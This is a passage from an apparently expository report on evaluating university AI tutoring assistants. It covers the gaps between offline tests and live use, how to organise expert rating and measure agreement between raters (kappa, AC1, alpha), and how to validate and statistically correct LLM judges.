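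The standard for judging answers certainly changed between the test and live use. A rater scoring correctness judges whether the mathematics is right, but the instructor had to decide whether an answer should stay on the course forum, where other students would read it and take it as approved. Convenience also affected the decision, since editing an answer often took more effort than adding to it or writing a new one. A comment from the instructor could mean that the answer was a good start. The live success rate is 26 percent if we count only the answers endorsed unchanged, and 55 percent if we count every answer the instructor kept.

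The test scores for fit (44.7 percent) and for comparison with the instructor (36 percent) were much closer to the instructor's later decisions than the score for correctness (75.3 percent). (The instructor also deleted 44.7 percent of the live answers, but the match with the share of test answers that fully fit is a coincidence.) Staff who want to predict what a teacher will approve should therefore look at how well the answers fit as well as how many are correct.

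The assistant and its input changed too. Many students posted photos of their notes, so the team had to add a step during the semester that turned images into text. That same semester, it also added a step that sorted questions by type and gave the model a different prompt for each. The 569 answers therefore came from several versions of the system, and the five instructors had tested the model only before these additions.

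The students were more satisfied than the instructor. Of the 105 survey respondents who had asked at least one question about the course content, 72.4 percent agreed that the answers were helpful. About 81 percent rated how well the answers matched what they had asked for as good or excellent. One reason may be that some students like long explanations. Of the 54 who wrote comments, about a third preferred the model's detailed steps to the instructor's usual short replies, but about another third wanted brief hints.

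But 72.4 percent is a share of students, not of answers. A student who received three good answers and two that the instructor deleted could still agree that the answers were helpful. The students were also judging a service in which the instructor removed poor answers and added to others, and about 30 percent of those who commented said they liked getting a quick answer followed by the instructor's confirmation. The survey therefore doesn't show how satisfied they would have been with the model alone.

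### Other ways a test can mislead

Even with realistic questions, staff may test a different system from the one students use. Developers usually test a model through its API, the connection that lets other programs use it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared API results with those from the ordinary chat pages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Many course assistants use the API themselves, so this gap may not affect them. But a test that bypasses the assistant's own prompt, search or image step also tests a different system from the one students use. The simplest safeguard is to send the test questions through the page that students will use.

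Most test sets also stop after one answer. *Marcel* (2025) describes an assistant for university applicants that had trouble with follow-up questions in live use. The follow-ups often left out what the applicant had said earlier, so the search returned irrelevant documents. The same could happen at KAIST if the assistant searched on a student's second message alone. A test set of complete, separate questions never triggers this fault. Staff can add some two-message questions to the set, with a reference answer for the second message.

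A harder problem is that students don't always cooperate with a tutor. Many tutoring tests reward answers that give a hint or ask a guiding question, on the assumption that the student will take it up. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption on more than 9,000 conversations from four benchmarks and five collections of real students' chatbot use. GPT-5-mini scored each student message for how far the student followed the tutor's lead, and the team converted the scores to a scale from −1 (the student overrides the tutor) to 1 (the student simply follows). Two people reviewed 282 conversations and on average agreed with 79 percent of the model's scores.

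The average score ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 in the benchmarks. It was 0.36 and 0.30 for two university chatbots instructed to give hints, and close to zero for two chatbots without such instructions. The remaining chatbot, from Khan Academy, averaged 0.68, but its collection consists of selected examples of good use.

Neagu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the chat window. A student who ignores a human tutor's question risks seeming rude or incapable, but there is no such risk in ignoring a chatbot. This is plausible, and there is some support for it in one of the benchmarks, where real students followed their human tutors with a score of 0.76. However, the four benchmarks and the Khan Academy collection come from school-level teaching, while the four collections with low scores come from universities, so age, subject and the student's freedom to leave could explain part of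 the gap.

Going around a hint isn't always bad for learning. In an example from Neagu and colleagues, a tutor asks a student to write down the quadratic formula, and the student asks whether another method would work. The question scores −0.5, but many teachers would welcome it. A student who just demands the solution would also score low, and we can't tell from the score which student learned more.

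Tests need to cover an assistant's later replies as well as its first. In one conversation from a university study platform, the chatbot gave hints until the student explicitly demanded the answer, and then revealed it. A test that ended after the first reply would have given this chatbot full marks for withholding the solution.

### Why recruited testers miss these failures

Recruited testers could expose such behavior by writing follow-up messages, but they have little reason to. A tester loses nothing if the assigned exercise stays unsolved, while a student may have a deadline that night and work for other courses. Kobler and colleagues point out that researchers typically recruit motivated volunteers, not exhausted students facing deadlines, and that this makes a tutor's teaching method look more successful than it is.

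Their own data show how much students' behavior can vary within a semester. The same biochemistry students first used a flexible tutor that gave answers when pressed, then a stricter one that kept to guiding questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, their resistance to guidance was 0.16 with the first tutor and 0.33 with the second. The stricter method may have caused the increase, or students may have had less patience near the end of the semester, and the study can't separate the two. Either way, a trial of the first tutor in the early weeks would have poorly predicted how students behaved with the second.

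Set tasks also limit what testers type. Testers tend to borrow the wording of the task sheet, which is clearer than a query like "Timetable?", and they have no half-finished program or photographed page of their own to ask about. If staff write the tasks from the documents, the collection always contains the answer, as in the UBC benchmark.

Better instructions can solve some of this. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) reports that some students tried to get complete solutions from a programming tutor that was supposed to give hints. Staff who know this can tell a few testers to get the solution by any means within ten minutes, or let testers bring their own unfinished homework. But staff can only write such instructions for behavior they expect, and the educators in the study by Xiao and colleagues failed to foresee most of the later misuse by users.

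### Test sets drawn from live queries

Using real student questions in tests would address much of this criticism. In the Warsaw and UBC tests, a model wrote the questions from documents. If staff instead draw them at random from last year's log, the test will contain the students' wording, their favorite topics and their requests for missing material. The Dodona set comes close to this, with randomly drawn questions and the student's code attached to each.

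Some evidence suggests that test rankings can carry over to more realistic questions. *EduGuard* (2026) compared several programming tutors on its main test and on questions from a public course forum, and the tutors ranked similarly on both. However, all of them gave answers with less support in the course material on the forum questions, because posts left out code or referred to files that the tutors did not have. The paper cautions that these public posts are not a classroom deployment.

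The EPFL study supports the reply only in part. Its past questions covered the right course and the right kinds of confusion, and the ratings for fit pointed to the problems that followed. But the team removed questions about logistics, and the instructor selected the test questions by hand rather than at random. The researchers also translated the questions from French into English, which may have made awkward wording clearer. Each step is reasonable, but together they made the test set less like the forum.

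No one at EPFL tried the same model on generated questions, so we can't say how much using past questions narrowed the gap. The remaining gap was large, and much of it came from the change of standard between the test and live use. More realistic questions can't fix that, because the raters have to make the same decision on the test as the teacher will make in live use.

The instructor could test how much the standard matters by deciding whether to endorse, edit, comment on or delete each of the 150 test answers. If the instructor deleted about 45 percent of them, the test questions would have predicted the forum results well, and the apparent drop in quality would come from comparing correctness on the test with approval on the forum. If the instructor deleted only 20 percent, the live questions were probably harder or the later versions of the system worse. With 150 answers, a result of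 45 percent would have a confidence interval of about 37 to 53 percent, which is precise enough to distinguish these cases. During development, the instructor took about three and a half hours to rate 40 answers from each candidate model, so rating 150 at that pace would take about 13 hours.

Some developers have largely given up on using tests to choose improvements. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes a team that used to choose them with sets of about 100 questions. Scores quickly passed 80 percent, and the confidence intervals were then too wide to show whether the next change helped. The team also cared most about outcomes that can't be judged from a single answer, such as whether the student gets the next exercise right. It had to remove personal data from the test sets and update them as users' behavior changed. The team now uses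 tests only to check that a change is fit to show to students. It then runs a live experiment for one or two weeks and keeps the change if the measured outcomes improve.

This works for a service with enough traffic, but most courses are too small. The EPFL forum received about 60 questions a week. A two-week experiment would produce about 120 answers, split between the old and new versions, and would be even less precise than the tests that the school tutoring team found too small. For a single course, testing on a few hundred past questions is a better way to choose between versions, even though the score may poorly predict how many live answers a teacher would approve.

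A new assistant has no log of live queries. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users before release, and the department's inbox or an old course forum may already contain that many. Staff should keep the vague questions and those that no document answers, and write down a good reply to each. A good reply to "Timetable?" might be a question about the student's year, and a good reply to a question about one student's scholarship payment might be the name of the office to contact.

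## Do expert raters agree enough to set the standard?

Reference answers, pass marks and ratings of live answers all depend on teachers' judgments. If two teachers would score the same answer differently, an assistant's score depends partly on which of them rated it. A careful procedure reduces this effect, and staff can measure what remains by having several people rate the same answers.

### How to organize the rating

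In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) carried out most steps of a sound procedure. Students in an introductory Python course explained in plain English what short pieces of code did. Nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 model then wrote 360 feedback messages on 90 of these explanations, and three of the researchers rated every message.

Feedback gets a separate score for each of five dimensions of quality: whether it acknowledges what the student got right, identifies a flaw, guides the student's next step, conceals the answer and sounds conversational. For example, feedback that walks the student through the correct answer gets full marks for guidance and none for concealment.

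Each dimension has a scale from 0 to 2, and a short description, or anchor, defines each point. The team had considered four points but found that so many levels were hard to tell apart reliably. Anchors are easier to apply with an example next to each. In one exercise, the code printed two numbers with the smaller one first, and the student had only restated its `if` and `else` branches. Three messages to this student got different scores for concealment:

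| Score | Anchor | What the message did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reveals nothing the student doesn't already know | Suggested summarizing the overall effect instead of going line by line |
| 1 | Reveals part of the answer, such as a key concept | Asked in what order the code prints the numbers |
| 0 | Gives the full answer or the exact missing piece | Stated that the function always prints the smaller number first |

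The teacher's reply in the `math.radians` case, which showed the student the line `x1 = math.radians(x1)`, would probably get a 0 on this scale. Course staff who consider that reply good need a different anchor, and they should find this out before rating starts.

A calibration round reveals such problems. Chen's three raters each scored the same 20 messages alone, then met to discuss their disagreements and refine the rubric. They held three of these rounds before rating the remaining messages.

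After calibration, raters should score alone, without seeing one another's scores or knowing who or what wrote the answer. Chen's raters did not know whether a message came from a teaching assistant or the model, but they could sometimes have guessed from its length. The model's messages averaged 61 words, while seven of the nine teaching assistants averaged fewer than 40. The EPFL instructors rated without blinding. They compared the model's answer with the course instructor's, side by side, and one of the five raters was the course instructor. That rater may have favored their own answers, and the others may have favored a colleague's out of loyalty.

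Measuring agreement requires several raters to score the same answers. If three people rate everything, as in Chen's study, the work triples. EPFL compromised by having all five instructors rate a shared set of 50 of the 150 questions. Staff should choose the shared answers at random and mix them in with the others, so that raters don't take extra care over them.

Chen and colleagues settled disputes by taking the median of the three scores, so a 0, a 2 and a 2 became a 2. This is quick and prevents a senior colleague from persuading the others to change their scores. But it also overrides a rater who was the only one to notice a wrong formula. For correctness, it is safer if the raters review disputed answers together and check the facts, for example by running the code. Either way, staff should keep the original scores, because agreement calculated after a discussion is mostly a result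 of that discussion.

Someone should also log every change to the rubric, with the date, the old and new wording, and the answer that prompted it. If the raters decide after 80 answers that a missing unit makes an answer incorrect, they have to rescore those 80 or report them separately from the later answers.

### Scores or pairwise choices

Raters can also compare two answers and pick the better one, as CS50's staff did, instead of scoring each answer. This is easier because they don't have to decide what score an answer deserves, and a strict rater and a lenient one can still make the same choice. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes two experiments by Henkel and Hills in which people rated students' reading. When the raters compared pairs instead of assigning categories, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.66 to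 0.80 for short written answers and from 0.70 to 0.78 for reading aloud.

The drawback is that raters choose an answer without giving reasons. In 2024, Abeysinghe and Circi, in *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications*, tested EdTalk, a chatbot that answers questions about education reports. Raters preferred its answers 47 percent of the time on average, but the developers couldn't tell from this what to improve. Scores on five dimensions were more useful. They showed, for instance, that the expert rater was dissatisfied with the answers to simple recall questions, which a system that looks up documents should handle well.

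A choice between two answers also does not show whether the better one is fit for a student to see, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from one for two versions to 45 for ten. Pairwise choices therefore suit a decision between two or three versions, but staff who want to know how often the assistant is wrong need scores.

### What the agreement statistics measure

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of answers to which the raters gave the same score. It makes no allowance for luck. Two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa and several related statistics correct for this with the same formula:

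(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would agree by chance. The result is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The statistics differ in the kinds of ratings they can handle and in how they estimate expected agreement.

| Statistic | When to use it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
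| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories such as pass and fail | Estimates chance from how often each rater uses each category |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, an ordered scale | Counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more raters, unordered categories | Extends the idea of kappa to a group |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, ordered or unordered scales, some scores missing | Compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance |
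| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered categories, with most answers in one of them | Expects less chance agreement the more lopsided the scores are |

With the common quadratic weights, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Alpha suits a plan like EPFL's, where some answers have five scores and others have two.

These statistics can give very different results for the same ratings. Suppose two raters mark 100 answers as pass or fail. Both pass 90 and both fail 2. They disagree on the other 8, and each rater fails 4 that the other passes. They therefore agree on 92 percent of the answers, and each passes 94.

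To estimate chance, kappa imagines two raters who hand out 94 passes and 6 fails at random. They would agree on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887 of the answers. Kappa is therefore

(0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

AC1 treats lopsided marks as a sign that the raters were rarely guessing. With two categories, its expected agreement is twice the share of passes times the share of fails, or 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 is

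(0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91

By kappa's estimate, chance alone produces nearly 89 percent agreement, which leaves about 11 points to gain, and the raters gained 3. By AC1's estimate, chance produces only 11 percent, so the raters achieved most of the possible agreement beyond chance. The high AC1 means that a second rater would usually give the same mark, but the low kappa is a warning that the raters can't reliably tell the few bad answers from the good ones.

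The table compares this case with two others. The last column gives the share of all fail marks that went to answers both raters failed. In the first case, the raters gave 12 fail marks in total, 4 of them to the two answers that both raters failed.

| Case | Both pass | Both fail | Split | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are rare | 90 | 2 | 8 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 33% |
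| Errors are common | 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 92% |
| The second rater passes everything | 94 | 0 | 6 | 94% | 0 | 0.94 | 0% |

In the third case, the second rater could have given the same ratings without reading any answers, yet agreement and AC1 are higher than in the first. Kappa detects this problem, but it is very unstable when errors are rare. If the raters in the first case had both failed the same one answer instead of two, and still disagreed on 8, kappa would be 0.16. With three shared fails it would be 0.39, although agreement would be 92 percent both times.

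A good assistant makes few errors, so its raters will usually be in this position. If two raters each failed 2.17 percent of answers, the error rate in the Colorado study, but never failed the same answer, they would still agree on nearly 96 percent of answers. It is best to publish the counts (90, 2 and 4 + 4 in our example) so readers can calculate any statistic they like. The counts also show how much the error rate depends on the rule for disputes. In our example, it is 2 percent if an answer fails only when both raters fail it, and 10 percent if one fail mark is enough.

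Staff can get a more stable estimate of agreement on bad answers by adding some to the shared set, such as answers that drew complaints. They then have to report agreement on the added answers separately, because kappa and percentage agreement both change with the proportion of bad answers.

### Where teachers agree and where they split

The EPFL instructors agreed on correctness for 92 percent of the shared questions, on fit to what the student wanted for 90 percent, on completeness for 86 percent and on relevance for 62 percent. They explained that a long answer could look like helpful elaboration or unnecessary detail, depending on the question. Agreement on relevance was lowest for easy questions, at 53 percent, where the model also tended to explain too much.

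Barghorn and colleagues report agreement only as percentages, and it is unclear whether agreement means that all five instructors chose the same score or that most of them did. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the gap in agreement between correctness and relevance. If we treat the percentages as agreement between two typical raters and estimate chance from the overall distribution of scores, kappa is about 0.8 for correctness and a little over 0.4 for relevance. Many studies report even less. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of research on AI in higher education in which 51.5 percent of the articles had no measure of reliability or coding protocol.

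Chen and colleagues report both percentages and quadratic weighted kappas. The ranges cover the three possible pairs of raters.

| Dimension | Same score | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges what is right | 71–78% | 0.52–0.61 |
| Identifies a flaw | 67–72% | 0.44–0.46 |
| Guides the next step | 79–83% | 0.52–0.60 |
| Conceals the answer | 77–80% | 0.67–0.75 |
| Sounds conversational | 92–94% | 0.24–0.46 |

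The last row shows the same pattern as the invented example, but with real raters. The raters gave almost every message a 2 for conversational tone, so a few disagreements were enough to lower kappa. One pair of raters agreed on 93.9 percent of messages and had a kappa of 0.24, while another pair agreed on 93.1 percent and had a kappa of 0.46.

Concealment has the highest kappas. Chen's raters were describing how much a message gave away, and had anchors for it, whereas CS50's staff, who were so divided over how much help is right, were choosing the answer they thought better for the student. Teachers can agree that a reply reveals the missing line of code and still disagree about whether it should.

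At CS50, this choice was related to teaching experience. The raters as a whole narrowly preferred the old prompt on debugging questions, by 53 to 46 percent, but that preference came from the newer staff. Eighteen of the 29 raters had been on the staff for at least two semesters and had taught before the Duck existed. These 18 preferred the new prompt, which gave less help, by 52 to 46 percent. The other 11 must therefore have preferred the old one by roughly 64 to 36 percent.

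Liu and colleagues do not report an agreement statistic for these choices, and the totals don't show how often the staff agreed. A 53 to 46 split could mean that they disagreed over every pair of answers, or that they unanimously preferred the old prompt for about half of the questions and the new one for the rest. The team mentions disagreements over single pairs, but a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha would show how common they were.

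Raters also need to know the subject. For EdTalk, Abeysinghe and Circi had an expert on the reports and a novice rate the answers to 40 questions on five-point scales. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.52 for clarity and only 0.12 for correctness. At EPFL, where all five raters had taught the course, they agreed most on correctness. A likely reason is that a novice can tell whether an answer is clear but often not whether it is true. The EdTalk figures are imprecise because they come from only two raters and 40 questions. The instructions were also thin, since they gave examples for only three of the five points and defined correctness only as how correct the response was.

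Some disagreement is about the question itself, before anyone reads the answer. For *How Do I ...?* (Neagu, Messer and colleagues, 2026), three people classified a tenth of the 943 questions that engineering students had asked a chatbot, using types such as requests for a definition or a procedure. Across four sets of categories, Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.472 and AC1 averaged 0.560. The team calculated AC1 because a few very common types can lower kappa artificially. The two figures are fairly close, so uneven categories explain little of the disagreement. The three raters chose three different types from the same list for a question about why a drag force couldn't go into a calculation of shear stress.

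These raters did not judge any answers. But two raters who interpret a question differently may also disagree about how well an answer fits it, even if they have the same standards.

### Error or a real difference about teaching

Many researchers treat disagreement between raters as error. They assume that every answer has a right score and that raters who miss it need a clearer rubric or more practice. On this view, the report should give one settled score for each answer and state how much the raters agreed before discussing their scores. A lot of disagreement is of this kind, as when a tired rater overlooks a minus sign or two raters understand "minor omission" differently.

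In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas and colleagues argue that disagreement about teaching is often legitimate. One experienced teacher may see a hint as "effective scaffolding" (support that lets students do the work themselves), while another sees it as "giving away the answer". If raters must discuss each case until they agree, the data no longer show their disagreement. On this view, the report should show the spread of the scores, for example that three of five instructors would have accepted an answer, and describe who the raters were.

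Discussion can raise agreement a great deal. *Beyond Agreement*, by Thomas and colleagues, cites a study by Nahum and colleagues in which two experts judged whether texts were factually consistent. Their Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.486 to 0.851 after they discussed their disagreements. The discussion probably improved the labels, because on a factual question one expert could point to a sentence that the other had missed. But the 0.851 doesn't show that two new experts would agree. If the question had been whether a hint was too generous, the same rise might only mean that one expert had given in.

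Staff can check whether disagreement comes from rater error or different standards by asking each rater to rescore 20 answers two weeks later without seeing the earlier scores. Raters who often contradict themselves are making errors. Those who stick to their own scores but differ from their colleagues probably have different standards.

Agreement statistics can also miss a difference in strictness between raters. Suppose that in our example the same rater had been stricter in all eight splits, instead of each rater being stricter in four. Agreement and AC1 would not change, and kappa would rise only from 0.29 to 0.31, but one rater would now fail 2 percent of the answers and the other 10 percent. Staff should therefore report each rater's pass rate. They should also have every rater score some answers from every version of the assistant, because a new version scored only by the strict rater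 will look worse than it is.

Some disagreements between raters are about course policy, and the person in charge of the course can settle them. They can decide, for instance, that an answer may show one line of code but never a complete function, and add this rule to the rubric with an example. A rater who then passes a complete function has made an error, even if they disagree with the rule. The agreement on concealment in Chen's study suggests that raters can apply such rules fairly consistently. The evaluation report has to state the rule, because raters on a course with a different rule would score the same answers differently.

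The agreement needed depends on how the scores will be used. Thomas and colleagues note that recommended minimums for kappa range from 0.4 to 0.8, and that one protocol for observing students in class certifies new observers at 0.6. Raters' random mistakes in both directions partly cancel out in an average over several hundred answers. They matter more when staff use a score to decide whether one answer can stay on the course forum. No fixed minimum kappa works for rare errors, because 92 percent agreement can give a kappa of 0.29 or 0.84, depending on how common the error is.

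The EPFL results suggest that experienced teachers of a subject agree enough on correctness for staff to report a single figure, as long as someone checks the disputed answers. A single figure would hide real differences between raters on how long an answer should be or how much help it should give, so for these staff should either report the range across raters or state the course's rule.

### When raters agree and are wrong

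Raters can agree because they all make the same mistake. Thomas and colleagues give the example of raters who measure students' engagement by whether they raise their hands. These raters would agree almost perfectly and miss every student who is engaged but quiet.

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, found a blind spot shared by highly qualified experts. Ten scientists and engineers, each with at least ten years of research experience, wrote questions about their own papers and commented freely on the answers from an assistant built on the open model Mixtral. All ten noticed places where it had misinterpreted their work, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct.

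The experts then reread the answers using a checklist of 34 questions about known kinds of error. This time, many of them (eight according to the paper's table, five according to its text) found invented citation details, such as wrong authors or journals. Rereading may also have helped, and no group reread the answers without the checklist to test this. But the second reading turned up no further misinterpretations and only a few errors of most other kinds, so the checklist was probably the main reason the experts found the citation errors.

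Some experts wanted full technical detail, and others found the same amount verbose. Such differences in taste lower an agreement statistic, but the unchecked citations would have raised it, because two of these experts rating the same answer without the checklist would probably both have passed its citations without looking at them. A course assistant that refers students to a slide can invent the slide number, and raters may miss this unless the rubric requires them to open the slide. The full checklist tired the experts, so a few questions about commonly overlooked errors would be more practical.

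A reference answer can also lead two raters to the same mistake, as when the expert and the automated judge both marked down the useful remark about rounding in the `math.radians` case.

Staff can test their raters by planting errors, as Li and colleagues did in their statistics chatbot. They might add 20 faulty answers to the real ones, with errors such as a changed sign, a wrong deadline or a citation of a nonexistent slide. Two raters could agree on 95 percent of all the answers and still both miss the same 8 planted errors, which means they catch only 60 percent of them. If real errors are about as hard to spot and the raters find errors in 3 percent of the real answers, the true rate is about 5 percent.

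## Can a language model do the rating?

A teacher who spends five minutes on each answer needs about 167 hours to rate 2,000 answers. A language model can rate them overnight. Kobler and colleagues report spending $145 on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 for their study of 12,650 messages, or just over a cent per message. At that price, staff could have a model rate every answer in the log. Before they rely on the model, they need to know how often its ratings would match an expert's and how to correct for those that don't.

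### What the judge reads and writes

An automated judge's prompt contains the material to judge, the rubric and the reply format. In the correctness prompt they used at EPFL, Barghorn and colleagues included the course passage, the student's question, the instructor's answer and the answer to be rated. They instructed the model to compare the two answers, ignore length unless the extra text is confusing, and return its reasoning and a score of 0, 1 or 2.

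Before it gives a score, the Dodona judge has to list the reference answer's core points, the points that the new answer lacks and the points that it adds, and then justify its verdict in a few sentences. Staff who disagree with a score can see from these lists where the judge went wrong.

At CS50, GPT-4 read two replies to the same student and, instead of scoring them, answered the question "Which response is from the better tutor?"

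An LLM judge may give different verdicts on the same query, so Liu and colleagues at CS50 ran theirs ten times on each of 50 student queries and took the most frequent choice. It made the same choice all ten times for 34 queries and at least eight times for 44. Repeated runs reduce random variation, but they can't remove consistent biases, such as judges' tendency to favor long or confident answers, answers in a particular position, and answers from the judge's own model.

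Cohn, Rayala and colleagues (2025) took precautions against some of this in *Personalizing Student-Agent Interactions Using Log-Contextualized Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. They had GPT-4o compare textbook passages that two search methods had found for high school students. As precautions, they used three differently worded prompts, a majority vote and a random order. GPT-4o's choices still had a weighted kappa of only 0.49 with the consensus of two researchers on 80 pairs.

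### With and without a reference answer

On a test set, the judge can compare each answer with an expert's. It has to recognize the same teaching points in different words, but it doesn't have to solve the problem. Live queries usually have no reference answer, so the judge has to work out a right answer itself. It may then fail on the same questions as the assistant, especially if both use the same model.

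Staff can give the judge the passages the assistant retrieved, but this mainly tests whether the passages support the answer. If one of them comes from last year's syllabus, the judge will probably mark an outdated deadline as correct.

Rating without a reference answer also has an advantage, because the rating doesn't depend on one expert's idea of a good answer. The Dodona judge is given neither the student's question nor the exercise, so in the `math.radians` case it had no basis for rating the remark on rounding as useful. A judge of live answers needs both, along with the earlier conversation.

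### Four validations that measure different things

| Study | What the model judged | Reference answer? | Human standard | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Mullem and colleagues (Dodona) | 100 answers, scored 0 to 5 | Yes | One expert | 55% same score, 91.7% within one point, weighted kappa 0.655 |
| Barghorn and colleagues (EPFL) | 150 answers, for correctness, relevance and completeness | Yes | Majority of instructors | 55.3% same score, on average |
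| Liu and colleagues (CS50) | 50 pairs of replies | No | Any of three human choices | 82% |
| Kobler and colleagues | Students' behavior in 248 conversations | No | One rater | GPT-5: correlations of 0.59 to 0.72 turn by turn, 0.31 to 0.49 on whole conversations |

Both figures are 55 percent, but an exact match is harder to get by chance at Dodona, where the scale has six points, than at EPFL, where the scales have three or four. The EPFL instructors rated 75.3 percent of the answers fully correct, 64 percent complete and 43.3 percent verbose but relevant. A program that gave every answer these three scores would have agreed with the instructors about 61 percent of the time, more often than the judge did.

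Such a program would never find a wrong answer, of course, so the judge may still be more useful. It did best on correctness. Only 6.7 percent of the answers were fully correct to the instructors and incorrect to the judge, and only 4 percent were the reverse. But 4 percent of 150 is six answers, and the instructors found only about 19 answers incorrect in total. The judge therefore gave full marks to roughly a third of the wrong answers. (The paper variously names the judge as o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, so it is unclear which model this result describes.)

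The 91.7 percent agreement at Dodona counts scores within one point of each other, which is a generous measure. Two people picking scores from 0 to 5 at random would be that close 44 percent of the time, and a one-point difference can turn a fail (2) into a pass (3). Van Mullem and colleagues also refined the judge's prompt on the same 100 answers they used to measure agreement, so agreement on new answers would probably be lower.

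Models wrote all 100 of those answers. The judge also scored the teachers' answers, although nobody had checked its scoring on answers written by people. If it gives teachers' brief replies lower scores than the expert would, part of the models' lead over the teachers comes from that difference in scoring.

The 82 percent match rate at CS50 depends on an unusual way of counting. The team counted a match if GPT-4 chose the same option as the developers, the largest group of all teaching fellows, or the largest group of experienced ones. With three options (either reply or "no difference"), a random guess would match a third of the time when these three human choices were the same, and two thirds of the time when they included two different options. The 82 percent therefore doesn't show how often GPT-4 would agree with a typical teaching fellow.

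Kobler and colleagues compare GPT-5's correlations to the weighted kappas between their two human raters, which ranged from 0.58 to 0.67. The two statistics aren't equivalent, because a judge that scored every conversation one point too high would correlate perfectly with the human rater but have a lower kappa. Models have shown this kind of shift when rating how much students were copying assignment questions into the chat, averaging 3.00 on a five-point scale where people averaged 1.49. In one course, the models flagged 72 percent of conversations for this, and people flagged 7 percent.

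Exact matches make a fairer comparison. Turn-by-turn scoring with GPT-5 matched the main rater on whether students were exploring or extracting answers in 72 percent of conversations, compared with 59 percent for the second human rater. On how engaged students were, GPT-5 matched the main rater in 44 percent and the second rater did in 55 percent. Overall, GPT-5 agreed with the main rater about as often as the second rater did. However, it was rating the students' messages, not the answers they received.

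### Validations from 2026

Several studies from 2026 found that, on other tasks, models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Xiao and colleagues had a model classify the instructions that educators had written for 214 chatbots. Its kappa with one of the researchers was 0.80, compared with 0.77 between two researchers on a different sample. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) used GPT-4o to score students' written answers to a science task. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.740 among the human raters and 0.752 with GPT-4o included. The researchers set their criteria in advance and checked the model on a random tenth of the answers before it scored the rest, which is a good procedure to copy.

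*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) comes closer to rating an assistant's answers. Eight experienced math tutors and a model rated the quality of responses, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.707. That correlation is fairly strong, but it doesn't show whether the model would pass the same answers as the tutors.

Judging whole conversations may also be more feasible than the GPT-5 results suggest, if each question is narrow. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026), the open model QwQ-32B checked 100 generated tutoring dialogues for specific faults, giving a pass or fail for each fault. It agreed with human experts at least 80 percent of the time on every criterion. However, if most dialogues pass a criterion, a judge can reach 80 percent agreement without finding many faults.

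Grading proofs went less well. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found substantial disagreement between a model's grades and those of teaching assistants in a proof-based course at Princeton.

None of these studies tested one of today's strongest models on answers to live student queries. Newer models may well agree with experts more often, but staff have to check this on their own assistant's answers. Comparing several judges with one another isn't enough. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) made this comparison for a dental hygiene coach and concludes that it can't show whether any judge is correct.

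### Correcting the judge with 100 expert ratings

A judge can be useful even if it makes mistakes, as long as staff measure them. Suppose a judge passes 85 percent of 2,000 live answers. Staff pick 100 of these at random, and experts rate them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had passed 86 of the 100, but the experts pass only 78. The judge was 8 points too generous on the sample, so we subtract 8 points from its overall result:

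85% − (86% − 78%) = 77%

This is the simplest form of a method called prediction-powered inference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the sum in a different order, which here gives 78% + (85% − 86%). The judge contributes the difference in brackets. It rated the sample one point higher than the whole log, so the experts' 78 percent is probably a little too high.

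To calculate a confidence interval, we also need to know how often the judge and the experts disagreed about the same answer. Suppose the 100 answers divide like this:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 75 | 11 |
| Judge fails | 3 | 11 |

We give each answer −1 if only the judge passed it, +1 if only the experts did, and 0 if they agreed. The correction is the average of these 100 numbers, (3 − 11) / 100 = −0.08. Their standard deviation is 0.37, so the standard error is 0.37 / √100 = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. The judge rated every answer in the log, so its 85 percent adds no sampling error. The 95 percent interval is 77 ± 1.96 × 3.7, or about 70 to 84 percent.

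If staff had treated the judge's verdicts as true, they would have reported 85 percent with an interval of 83 to 87, which is narrow and excludes the corrected estimate. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, uncorrected intervals never contained the true value when the judge's bias was large, while corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should.

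The 100 expert ratings alone would have given 78 percent, with an interval of 70 to 86. Adding 2,000 automated ratings therefore made the result only slightly more precise. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many expert ratings the combination is worth:

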